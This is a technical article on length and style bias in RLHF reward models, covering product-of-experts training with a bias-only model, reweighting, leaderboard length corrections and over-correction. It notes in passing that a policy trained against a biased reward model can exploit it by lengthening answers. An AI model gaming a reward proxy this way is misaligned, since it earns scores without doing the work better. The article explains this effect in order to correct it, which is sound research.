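# Training reward models with a bias-only partner: product of experts, learned mixins and the residual reward

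## Reward models, length bias and the idea of a bias model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of language models train one on human judgements and then use its scores in place of human ratings, since people cannot rate every response that a long training run produces. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and has three stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example responses, train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, and then train the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

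Reward models also learn unintended patterns. The most familiar is length bias, the tendency to score longer responses higher regardless of quality. One remedy, adapted from work on text classifiers, trains the reward model alongside a second, deliberately limited model. The limited model learns the shortcut, the reward model must account for the rest, and only the reward model is used in the last stage.

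### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Comparing two answers is easier for an annotator than writing a good one, so reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, the response the annotator preferred (the chosen response) and the other response (the rejected response). The "helpful and harmless" dataset from the AI company Anthropic already comes in this form. OpenAssistant, a corpus of more than 10,000 conversation trees that people wrote and annotated, instead has several ranked responses to each prompt. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) split each ranking into all its pairwise comparisons. A ranking of k responses yields k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four ranked answers give six, and the top-ranked answer is the chosen response in three of them. This left 22,065 examples for training the reward model.

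The reward model itself is usually a fine-tuned language model with one extra linear layer on top, which turns the network's representation of the whole text into a score r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. To connect scores with choices, practitioners use the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) = σ(Δr), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

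The difference Δr is the reward margin. Training minimises the average of −log σ(Δr) over all pairs, which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the model. At a margin of 0, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a margin of −2 gives a loss of 2.13.

The loss depends only on the margin Δr, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt. The slope of the loss with respect to Δr has size 1 − σ(Δr), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. Pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin therefore have little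 effect on training, whatever the reason it gets them right.

### Training a policy against the score

In the last stage the language model under training, called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT),

where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model from which the policy started. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of log(π(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x)). In practice trainers subtract β times this log-ratio from the score of each sampled response, so the policy pays for answers that its starting point would have found unlikely.

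For a single prompt, the policy that maximises this objective has a closed form: π*(y | x) is proportional to π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If β = 0.1 and the starting model would write two responses equally often, the optimal policy writes a response that scores one point higher e^10, or about 22,000, times as often as the other. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but the formula shows how a small, consistent advantage in score can come to dominate the policy's output. When Chen and colleagues raised β, the policy stayed closer to the starting model and response length grew more slowly, but the language model GPT-4, which they used as a judge, rated the policy's answers less favourably.

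### Why length is a shortcut

Annotators tend to choose the longer answer. In the OpenAssistant test pairs of Chen and colleagues, the chosen response is the longer one 66% of the time. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 58% for the Anthropic test pairs. Always picking the longer response therefore scores about 66% on OpenAssistant, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary reward model of Chen and colleagues, which is built on a seven-billion-parameter language model.

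Four points is a thin return, and the split by length shows where it comes from.

| Reward model | Test pairs | Chosen response is longer | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen longer | Accuracy, chosen shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B base (Chen and colleagues) | OpenAssistant | 66% | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base (Zhao and colleagues) | Anthropic | 58% | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
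| Gemma2-9B base (Zhao and colleagues) | Anthropic | 58% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |

A reward model whose mistakes were unrelated to length would be about equally accurate in the last two columns. The OpenAssistant model is right less than half the time when the annotator preferred the shorter answer. Its row implies that, ignoring pairs of equal length, it scores the longer response higher in about 78% of pairs, whereas annotators preferred the longer one in 66%. In the other 22%, where it scores the shorter response higher, it is right about 60% of the time. So it has learned something about content, but little that counteracts its bias toward length. The two Anthropic models score the longer response higher in about 65% and 69% of pairs, so the bias is milder on data where annotators preferred the longer response less often. The two studies also used different base models, so the difference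 can't all be attributed to the annotators' preferences.

A reward model can learn to favour length even when the fitting works as it should. Suppose a model can see only which of two responses is longer. If the longer response is preferred in 66% of pairs, the model minimises the Bradley-Terry loss by giving it a fixed lead of ln(0.66/0.34), about 0.66 points, and its average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.641. At 58%, the best lead is 0.32 and the loss falls only to 0.680. These gains in prediction are easy to achieve, because length can be read off the text, whereas judging whether an answer is correct takes knowledge. A model that minimises this loss should therefore use length. This becomes a problem when the score is used as a target for a policy instead of to predict preferences between existing responses, because the policy can make any answer longer.

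A held-out test set will not reveal length bias, because its pairs come from the same annotators and share the same correlation between length and preference. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, describe length as a confounder, a nuisance feature tied to both the content of a response and the annotator's label. A reward model that relies on length can look nearly perfect on held-out pairs and still give the policy misleading rewards once the policy's text drifts from the training data. Shen and colleagues also scored 4,000 outputs of a fine-tuned model with an ordinary reward model trained on the Anthropic data, and the scores rose strongly with length.

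However, some of the correlation between human preference and length is legitimate. A thorough explanation with supporting evidence is usually longer than a vague one, and some users ask for detail. Zhao and colleagues raise this as a limitation of their work and leave open whether the correlation should be zero. Removing all influence of length from the score may therefore remove part of what annotators were rewarding.

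### Other surface cues

Length has drawn the most attention, partly because it is easy to count, but more recent tests show that reward models also respond to other features of presentation. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six openly released reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers separately. When both answers had equal formatting, the models picked the correct one 73% to 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose to between 84% and 92% when the correct answer had the better formatting, and fell to between 34% and 54% when the incorrect answer did, with four of the six below 50%. Adding polite phrases to the incorrect answers in one test set also lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%.

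*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) splits the pairs of another benchmark, RewardBench, by whether the preferred response had more or less of each of five cues (length in characters, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text). A reward model called FsfairX was right on 95.1% of pairs in which the preferred response was longer and 77.9% of those in which it was shorter. The figures were 93.2% and 75.6% for paragraph breaks and 90.8% and 71.1% for exclamation marks, but there was no such gap for word overlap. A smaller model, GRM, had almost no gap for length (89.9% against 89.3%) and a moderate one for exclamation marks.

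GRM still has the problem. On RM-Bench the same model scored 86.7% when style favoured the correct answer and 45.7% when style favoured the incorrect one. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, which scored nearly the same across RewardBench's length split, fell from 92.8% to 52.4%. How biased a reward model looks depends a good deal on how hard it is to judge the content of the test pairs, and a strong model can ignore style when the pairs are easy. A fix aimed at token counts may not correct for the effects of bold text and exclamation marks.

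### Letting a weak model take the shortcut

The obvious fixes for length bias do not work well. We can't hide the length of a response from a reward model that has to read it. Discarding every pair that length alone predicts correctly would leave about one pair in three on data like the OpenAssistant test pairs. The shorter response wins in all the remaining pairs, so the reward model would learn to prefer shorter responses instead.

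The bias-model approach keeps all the data. Developers first train a weak model that, ideally, can use only the shortcut. They then train the main reward model so that the sum of the two models' scores predicts the annotators' choices. Pairs that the weak model already predicts confidently have little effect on the main model, while pairs it gets wrong have a large effect. After training, developers discard the weak model and use the main model alone. The method depends on the weak model capturing the shortcut and little else.

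The rule for combining the two models predates its use against bias. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed multiplying the probability distributions of several simple models, which he called experts, and renormalising the result. He wanted sharp models of complicated data. In a model of sentences, for example, one expert could cover tense agreement and another the agreement in number between subject and verb, and a sentence would be probable only if both experts gave it a high probability. Hinton kept every expert in the product and was not trying to correct for bias.

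In 2019 two groups working on language tasks independently used the product to remove shortcuts. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) covers several tasks, including answering questions about images. If "tennis" is the usual training answer to questions beginning "What sport", a system can do well without looking at the picture. Clark and colleagues trained a bias-only model that saw only the question type, trained the full model in an ensemble with it, and then tested the full model alone. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) covers the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers had often written contradictions by negating the original sentence, so the word "not" signalled a contradiction. He and colleagues trained a biased classifier on features such as the second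 sentence alone, froze it, and fitted the main classifier to its residual, meaning what the biased classifier left unexplained. They argued against simply deleting words like "not", because the task needs their meaning and only their relation to the label is unreliable. Response length likewise carries information a reward model needs, though its relation to the label is unreliable.

Both groups trained in two steps. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, instead trained the bias-only model and the main model together, which they considered more convenient. They stopped the bias-only model's loss from updating any parameters the two models shared. Otherwise, the main model could have picked up the shortcut through those parameters.

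Shen and colleagues extended the joint version to reward models in 2023, with length as the target, and both Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues cite them for the approach. In the earlier work on classifiers, researchers started from a bias they could name and built the bias-only model around it by choosing what input it received. Shen and colleagues instead made their bias model small and added noise to its input, expecting it to rely on length without being given length as an explicit feature. The designer therefore does not have to specify the shortcut, but nothing forces the weak model to learn length rather than some other easy feature, including one that annotators had good reason to reward.

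## Product of experts: training on the sum of two rewards

For preference pairs, a product of experts amounts to adding the two models' scores, and most of the bias model's effects on training follow from this addition.

### From multiplied probabilities to added scores

Take a prompt with two responses, A and B. Let Δr be the main model's score for A minus its score for B, and let Δb be the same difference for the bias model, whose scores are written b. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each outcome gives:

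- A preferred: σ(Δr) · σ(Δb)
- B preferred: σ(−Δr) · σ(−Δb)

These two products add up to less than one, so the next step divides each of them by their sum. The division leaves their ratio, the odds, unchanged. Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the odds of A against B are

e^Δr · e^Δb = e^(Δr + Δb),

and the probability with those odds is σ(Δr + Δb).

Suppose the main model gives A a 60% chance and the bias model gives it 80%. The products are 0.48 for A and 0.08 for B, which renormalise to 0.857 and 0.143. In log-odds, 0.41 and 1.39 add up to about 1.79, and σ(1.79) is also 0.857. If the bias model gives A 50%, its margin is 0 and the combined probability equals the main model's.

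The sum Δr + Δb equals [r(x, A) + b(x, A)] − [r(x, B) + b(x, B)], so a product of two Bradley-Terry models is a single Bradley-Terry model whose score is r + b. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives an older form of the rule, in which each item has a positive strength p = e^r and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. In this form, the same result follows because multiplying the strengths from two models adds their scores.

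With Δr and Δb now standing for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the training loss for a pair is

−log σ(Δr + Δb).

If developers freeze the bias model, Δb is a fixed number for each pair, and they train the main model as usual with that offset added. Shen and colleagues describe their reward model as a product of experts, though their published formula takes logarithms of the scores themselves. To handle several shortcuts, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiply in one bias-only model per shortcut. For preference pairs, this would mean adding a separate margin for each shortcut, such as length or formatting.

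### How hard each pair pulls

The slope of the loss with respect to Δr determines how strongly a pair affects the main model, and its size is now 1 − σ(Δr + Δb). When the main model has no preference yet (Δr = 0), the size is 0.12 for a pair that the bias model already ranks correctly with Δb = 2. It is 0.50 if the bias model has no preference either, as in ordinary training. If the bias model favours the rejected response by 2 points, the size is 0.88, about seven times as large as in the first case.

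Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, plotted this slope for a two-class classifier trained with a frozen weak model. The weak model shifts the curve sideways. For a pair with Δb = −2, the main model needs a margin of 4 before the pull drops to 0.12, whereas for a pair with Δb = 2 the pull is already 0.12 at a margin of 0.

He and colleagues rearrange the loss in a way that shows where the extra force comes from. For preference pairs their rearrangement reads

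−log σ(Δr + Δb) = −log σ(Δr) − log σ(Δb) + log Z, with Z = σ(Δr)σ(Δb) + σ(−Δr)σ(−Δb).

On the right-hand side, −log σ(Δr) is the ordinary loss, and −log σ(Δb) is constant when the bias model is frozen. Z is the probability that the two models would pick the same response if each sampled from its own probabilities. The product therefore trains the main model on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for agreeing with the bias model. At Δr = 0, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to Δr has magnitude 0.50. The penalty reduces this by 0.38 when Δb = 2 and increases it by 0.38 when Δb = −2.

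The effect on length appears when the pulls are summed over a dataset. Suppose annotators preferred the longer response in 66 of 100 pairs, the proportion in the OpenAssistant test set. In ordinary training from Δr = 0, those 66 pairs push the main model towards length with a total of 33, and the other 34 push against it with 17. The net push of 16 teaches the model to favour length. If we add a bias model that sees only which response is longer and has learned the best fixed lead of 0.66 points, each of the 66 pairs pulls with 0.34 and each of the 34 with 0.66. Both totals are 22.4, so the net push towards length is zero, while every pair still pulls towards the other features that distinguish its chosen response.

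The correction removes some of the training signal. In this example the total pull of the 100 pairs at the start falls slightly, from 50 to about 45, but a shortcut that is right 95% of the time would leave only 9.5. Clark and colleagues raise this as a possible problem with their own methods, because training does little to make the main model solve examples that the bias-only model handles well. They would prefer a method that made it solve those examples without the bias. Sanh and colleagues saw this limit in an experiment with 20,000 training examples, each with a planted prefix that usually gave away the label. When the prefix was right in at least 60% of examples, the product stayed more accurate than ordinary training, but its accuracy also fell as that share approached 100%, because hardly any examples remained in which the prefix was wrong.

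Sanh and colleagues also trained on a combination of the product's loss and the ordinary loss, to recover accuracy on data like the training set. They trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary training gave 84.5% on the standard test and 26.7% on adversarial pairs, in which the two sentences share many words but the second does not follow from the first. The product alone gave 81.4% and 56.4%, and the combination gave 83.3% and 41.4%. The combination ends up in between because the ordinary loss puts back part of the shortcut. In the example with 66% longer winners, a main model that could see only length would learn a lead of 0.66 under the ordinary loss, 0 under the product and about 0.35 under an equal mix of the two.

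### Fixed weights are a different method

A simpler way to use a bias model is to give each training example a fixed weight. In the baseline of Clark and colleagues, the weight is one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. For a preference pair that weight is 1 − σ(Δb), and the pull becomes (1 − σ(Δb)) · (1 − σ(Δr)). At Δr = 0 this is half the product's pull for every pair, so the two methods start out in the same direction. Their directions differ once the main model has learned something.

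| Bias margin Δb | Main margin Δr | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Fixed weight 1 − σ(Δb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (bias model right) | −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| −2 (bias model wrong) | −2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In the top row, the pair fits the shortcut but the main model gets it badly wrong. The fixed weight was set low before training began, so the pair does little to correct the error. Under the product, the main model's error cancels the bias model's lead, and the pull returns to 0.50. In the bottom row, the shortcut favors the wrong response and the main model already favors the right one by 2 points. With a fixed weight, this pair has little further effect on training, whereas under the product it continues to affect training until the main model's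 lead also outweighs the bias model's error.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough main model, these differences would not matter. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that the product has the same ideal solution as weighting each example by the inverse of the bias model's probability for its label. For preference pairs that solution is Δr = L − Δb, where L is the log-odds that annotators prefer one response to the other. Clark and colleagues' weights give the same solution when there are only two labels, because a pair in which A won has weight σ(−Δb), a pair in which B won has weight σ(Δb), and the ratio of these is the same as the ratio of the inverse probabilities. For reward models, the choice between the two methods therefore depends on how training behaves with finite data and whether it gets close to the ideal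 solution.

With three or more labels, reweighting and the product of experts can differ even in the ideal case. Clark and colleagues built a dataset in which a planted token almost always named one of the two wrong answers. The bias-only model could rule that answer out but gave the correct one a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were almost uniform and had little effect. Reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy, against 68.1% for ordinary training, 77.3% for the product and 78.9% for a model trained without the bias. Preference pairs have no third option to exclude, so a bias model at 50% gives no information about which response is preferred.

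The comparison is less clear on natural shortcuts. On adversarial reading comprehension, the product scored 47.2 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, against 42.5 for ordinary training and 41.6 for reweighting. On the adversarial sentence-pair test, the BERT model reached 67.9% with the product and 69.2% with reweighting, up from 62.4%. This test is the most like preference pairs, because Clark and colleagues made the bias-only model treat two of its three labels alike. Their results there varied widely between runs, so the 1.3-point gap is weak evidence that reweighting is better.

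Weighting can also overcorrect. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues proposed the debiased focal loss, which weights each example by (1 − p)², where p is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. With two labels, squaring the weights doubles the correction, so the ideal main model would have Δr = L − 2Δb. In the length example, it would score shorter responses 0.66 points higher. In their classification experiments, the focal loss did well but was not reliably better than the product. On a fact-checking test designed so that the claim alone doesn't reveal the label, the focal loss raised accuracy from 56.5% to 64.0%, and the product raised it to 66.3%. On a set of hard sentence pairs, BERT gained 2.5 points with the focal loss and 1.6 with the product.

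Papers don't always use "product of experts" to mean the same method. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses the term for a loss that multiplies each example's ordinary loss by the inverse of the bias model's confidence raised to a chosen power. It never adds the bias model's scores to the main model's, so each example's weight stays the same throughout training. Readers comparing results across papers should treat it as reweighting.

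Reweighting remains a serious option for reward models. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on a nine-billion-parameter base and estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. Length and formatting favour the correct answer in the Easy part and the incorrect one in the Hard part. They then solved for weights that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy. Overall accuracy went from 66.9% to 66.4%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. RM-Bench was used both to choose the weights and to measure the result, so the gain on Hard is less surprising than it looks. Still, the weights do much more than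 those from a length-only bias model could. Wang and colleagues cite figures of 56% to 63% for how often the longer response wins in open preference datasets, and even at 63% a length-only bias model would give weights of just 0.37 and 0.63.

### Bayes' rule and the independence assumption

Clark and colleagues use Bayes' rule to justify adding the log-odds from a shortcut and from everything else to get the annotator's log-odds. Let c be the label, s the shortcut features (here, length) and o all the other information in the example.

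1. Bayes' rule, applied with o already known, gives P(c | s, o) ∝ P(c | o) · P(s | c, o).
2. Assume that s and o are independent once the label is known. Then P(s | c, o) = P(s | c).
3. Bayes' rule again gives P(s | c) ∝ P(c | s)/P(c), so P(c | s, o) ∝ P(c | o) · P(c | s)/P(c).

The full prediction is thus the product of the prediction from the other information and the prediction from the shortcut, divided by the label prior P(c), which is how common each label is overall. Both factors already contain the prior, so without the division the product would count it twice. Clark and colleagues left out the division in practice because the labels were equally common in one of their tasks, the bias-only model could not easily learn a prior in the question-answering tasks, and they wanted to remove the prior anyway in the task with images.

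For preference pairs, the prior cancels. The label records whether A or B won, and in pairs listed in random order each wins half the time, so P(c) is the same for both outcomes. The reward model can't learn a preference for one position either, because it scores each response separately and swapping A and B only flips the sign of Δr + Δb. In log-odds, step 3 then becomes the sum from the start of this section, where Δb is the evidence from length and Δr is the evidence from everything else. If length alone gives A a 66% chance of winning and everything else gives it 70%, the two together give it 82%.

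The main model also has access to the length, so the method relies on training to push it into the role of P(c | o), with the bias model already filling the role of P(c | s). This requires the bias model's probabilities to be accurate, not just its choice of winner. If annotators prefer the longer response 66% of the time but the bias model predicts 80%, the bias model gives the longer response a lead of 1.39 points instead of 0.66, and the main model has to favor the shorter response by 0.72 to correct the sum. Xiong and colleagues proved, for two equally common labels, that once the error in the bias model's probabilities passes a threshold, debiasing gets worse as the error grows. They also found that commonly used bias-only models gave inaccurate probabilities on two standard datasets. To fix this, they adjust the bias model before the main training begins, in the simplest version by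 dividing all its scores by one fitted constant.

The independence assumption in step 2 is harder to satisfy. Length and quality can be correlated overall, since annotators may reward both, but once we know which response won, its length must be independent of its other merits. That fails when one feature produces the other. For example, covering four relevant points instead of two makes an answer longer. In the extreme case, the more complete answer is always the longer one. If annotators prefer it 66% of the time, completeness and length each predict 66% on their own. Adding their log-odds would give 79%, although the true figure is still 66%. When developers train the main model against a frozen length model on such data, the length model already accounts for the whole preference, so the main model learns no reward for completeness.

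Independence also fails when the value of length depends on the prompt. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response 80% of the time when the user asks for an explanation and 52% of the time when the user asks for a fact, with equally many prompts of each kind. A bias model that sees only length learns the average, 66%, and applies it to both. To fit the data, the main model, which can read the prompt, needs a lead of 0.72 for longer explanations and a lead of 0.58 for *shorter* factual answers, even though annotators hardly cared how long the factual answers were.

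Clark and colleagues produced this failure deliberately. In 80% of their examples, a planted token indicated the correct label nine times out of ten, and in the rest it was random. A marker that the bias-only model could not see showed which kind of example it was. Where the token was random, the main model trained with the product gave an average probability of 22.5% to the label the token indicated, whereas an unbiased model would give it about 33%. The main model had learned to subtract the bias model's prediction where it was unreliable. On test data with the token randomised, the product reached 71.9% accuracy, against 78.9% for training without the bias. Their remedy, the learned mixin, lets the weight of the bias model vary with the input.

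### The same sum in evaluation

Judges of chatbot answers also favour long ones, so researchers who rank chatbots face the same problem as those who train reward models. Two well-known leaderboards correct for this by fitting a sum of terms, with a separate term for length or style, and leaving that term out when ranking the chatbots.

AlpacaEval has a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) compare each system's answers to 805 instructions with the answers of a fixed baseline system, and reports how often the system wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the judge's preference for system m over baseline b (here the name of the baseline, not a bias score) as

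P(m preferred) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh((len_m − len_b)/std) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

In this formula θ is a system's overall strength, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x and ψ is how strongly a system's performance varies with difficulty. The middle term takes the difference in length between the two answers, divides it by the standard deviation of such differences, and passes it through tanh, so that ever longer answers earn less and less. The coefficient φ says how much length sways the judge in that comparison. The corrected win rate leaves out the length term:

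corrected win rate = 100 · average over x of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

This estimates how often the system would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The length term corresponds to Δb. It is zero when the answers have equal length and changes sign when the two systems are swapped. Dubois and colleagues point out that adding any term with these properties keeps the result a proper win rate, in which a system scores 50% against itself.

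The correction made the benchmark harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to answer concisely or in as much detail as possible, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers from two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This rise is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so it is only suggestive.

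Chatbot Arena has adopted a similar correction for human votes. Its ordinary ranking is a Bradley-Terry regression in which each system has one strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published by the organisation behind the site, adds style features to that regression:

P(left answer wins) = σ( X·β + Z·γ ).

The vector X has a 1 for the system on the left, a −1 for the system on the right and zeros elsewhere, so X·β is the difference between the two systems' strengths. Z holds the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, each divided by the sum of the two answers' values and then normalised. Before normalisation, the length difference is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The leaderboard ranks systems by β alone.

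With all four features in the regression, the coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for lists, headers and bold text. The correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, and with length included it fell to 0.031, because answers with lists tend to be long. Two bias models trained separately, one on lists and one on length, would each include this shared effect, so adding their margins would count it twice. Fitting all the shortcuts in one bias model would avoid this, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues kept their bias-only models separate on purpose, to avoid learning relations between the shortcuts.

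Correlation between length and quality causes the same difficulty here as in training. LMSYS warn that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and that their regression can't separate the two effects. Dubois and colleagues had to decide whether to attribute the shared effect to length or to the system's strength. A developer could exploit the wrong choice by cutting every weak answer down to a few characters and leaving the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. For GPT-4 answers truncated this way, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. A small penalty on the length coefficient φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, because it makes the regression explain as much as it can by the system's strength and only the remainder by length.

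Training with a frozen bias model assigns credit in the opposite order. The bias model is fitted first, so credit for everything length can predict goes to length, including whatever length shares with quality, and the main model fits only the remainder. On a leaderboard, that order would reward truncated answers. In reward-model training, it lowers the value of thoroughness whenever thorough answers are long.

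Dubois and colleagues suggest that their correction could also be applied in RLHF to an already trained reward model. On a leaderboard, the strengths θ and β are single numbers for a whole system and cannot vary with the length of a particular answer, so leaving out the length term removes length from the individual comparison. But the main reward model reads the full response and can work out its length, so discarding b removes length from the reward only if training has kept it out of r.

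## What is left for the main model to learn

The residual, Δr = L − Δb, represents quality with the length bias removed only if the bias model has captured the bias and nothing else. A frozen length model also captures the quality that comes with length, so the main model can end up penalising length.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. For a pair of responses A and B, let q be the difference in quality and ℓ the difference in length, A minus B. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.4, so the longer answer tends to be the better one. The annotators' log-odds of preferring A are

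L = q + 0.5ℓ.

Annotators respond to quality and also give half a point for every standard deviation of extra length. The ideal reward margin is q alone.

Suppose developers could observe L directly and fitted a length model to it by least squares. Its slope would be

cov(L, ℓ)/var(ℓ) = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

Only 0.5 of this slope is bias. The other 0.4 is quality that length happens to predict. If the developers freeze the length model at 0.9ℓ, the main model learns

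q + 0.5ℓ − 0.9ℓ = q − 0.4ℓ.

When two answers are equally good but one is a standard deviation longer, this main model scores the longer one 0.4 points lower, whereas an ordinary reward model would have scored it 0.5 points higher. The correction has replaced a preference for long answers with an almost equally strong preference for short ones, which is known as over-correction.

The main model's penalty on length depends only on how strongly length and quality are correlated, not on the size of the annotators' length bias. If annotators added *a* points per standard deviation of length, the length model would learn (*a* + 0.4)ℓ and the main model would still learn q − 0.4ℓ. This holds even when *a* = 0, where the annotators have no length bias and an ordinary reward model would have learned q.

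### Partial regression

Statisticians call this calculation partial regression. According to the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, the coefficient on any one variable in a least-squares regression on several variables can be found by removing everything the other variables predict linearly from that variable, then regressing the outcome on what remains. Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh published the result in 1933, when economists disagreed about whether to remove time trends from their data beforehand or include a trend in the regression. They showed that both methods give the same coefficients, and Michael Lovell extended the proof to arbitrary sets of variables in 1963.

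In the example, removing length from quality leaves q − 0.4ℓ. Regressing L on this gives a coefficient of 0.84/0.84 = 1, which is the correct weight on quality. An economist who wanted that weight could stop here and apply it to q. Reward-model developers instead use the residual margin itself as the reward, and that margin contains q − 0.4ℓ rather than q.

A developer who could measure quality directly would regress L on q and ℓ together, find weights of 1 and 0.5, and drop the length term, leaving q. The chatbot leaderboards come close to this by fitting each system's strength together with the length coefficient. A reward model's developer has no separate measure of quality to put in the regression, because quality is what the model is supposed to learn.

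*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a family of corrections that estimate how strongly a reward relies on one feature and subtract that feature's contribution. The standard version is Frisch-Waugh-Lovell partialling-out, whose coefficient depends on which other features the developer includes. In one example, the coefficient is 0.9 when length is the only feature, which over-corrects, and 0.5 when quality is also included, which is exactly right.

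Lamparth and colleagues trace over-correction to two causes. The first is subtracting too much of a feature that really is spurious, which a smaller coefficient fixes. The worked example is of this kind, because subtracting 0.5ℓ instead of 0.9ℓ would leave q. The second is subtracting a feature whose influence was partly legitimate, which rescaling generally doesn't fix. As an earlier case of this, they cite HEX, a 2019 image classification method that projects texture out of a classifier. Its developers reported that their texture representation also absorbed information about what the image showed, and that accuracy fell when the projection removed it.

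Lamparth and colleagues also found direct evidence of over-correction in reward models when they re-tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across all responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest of the five reward models ended with negative correlations, and three of these correlations were larger in absolute value than the original ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models ended with positive correlations. The fitted curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt, and only the latter affect which answer wins. A bias model trained on preference pairs avoids this error because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but it still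 has the problem in the worked example.

### The same example with the logistic loss

Reward models learn from choices, so developers never observe L. They would fit the length model with the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives a smaller slope. At a given length difference, the annotators' log-odds have mean 0.9ℓ and variance 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, the variance of the part of quality that length doesn't predict. From the length model's point of view this variation is noise, and it pulls the predicted probabilities towards one half. A common approximation treats σ(z) as the normal distribution function of z/1.7, which gives a slope of

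0.9/√(1 + 0.84/1.7²) ≈ 0.79.

Minimising the loss numerically gives 0.77, so the approximate value of 0.79 is good enough here. With 0.79ℓ frozen, the main model learns approximately q − 0.29ℓ. The longer of two equally good answers still scores lower, by 0.29 points per standard deviation of length instead of 0.4.

| Reward margin | Weight on length | Correlation with length | Correlation with quality |
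|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, q + 0.5ℓ | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Main model, least squares, q − 0.4ℓ | −0.4 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Main model, logistic loss, q − 0.29ℓ | −0.29 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Quality, q | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |

In this example, quality has a correlation of 0.4 with length, so a good reward should also correlate with length. The least-squares main model has no correlation with length, and it correlates slightly less with quality than the uncorrected reward does. It would beat the uncorrected reward only if the annotators' weight on length were above about 0.59. The logistic main model does better because its length model is too weak to remove all of the correlation with length.

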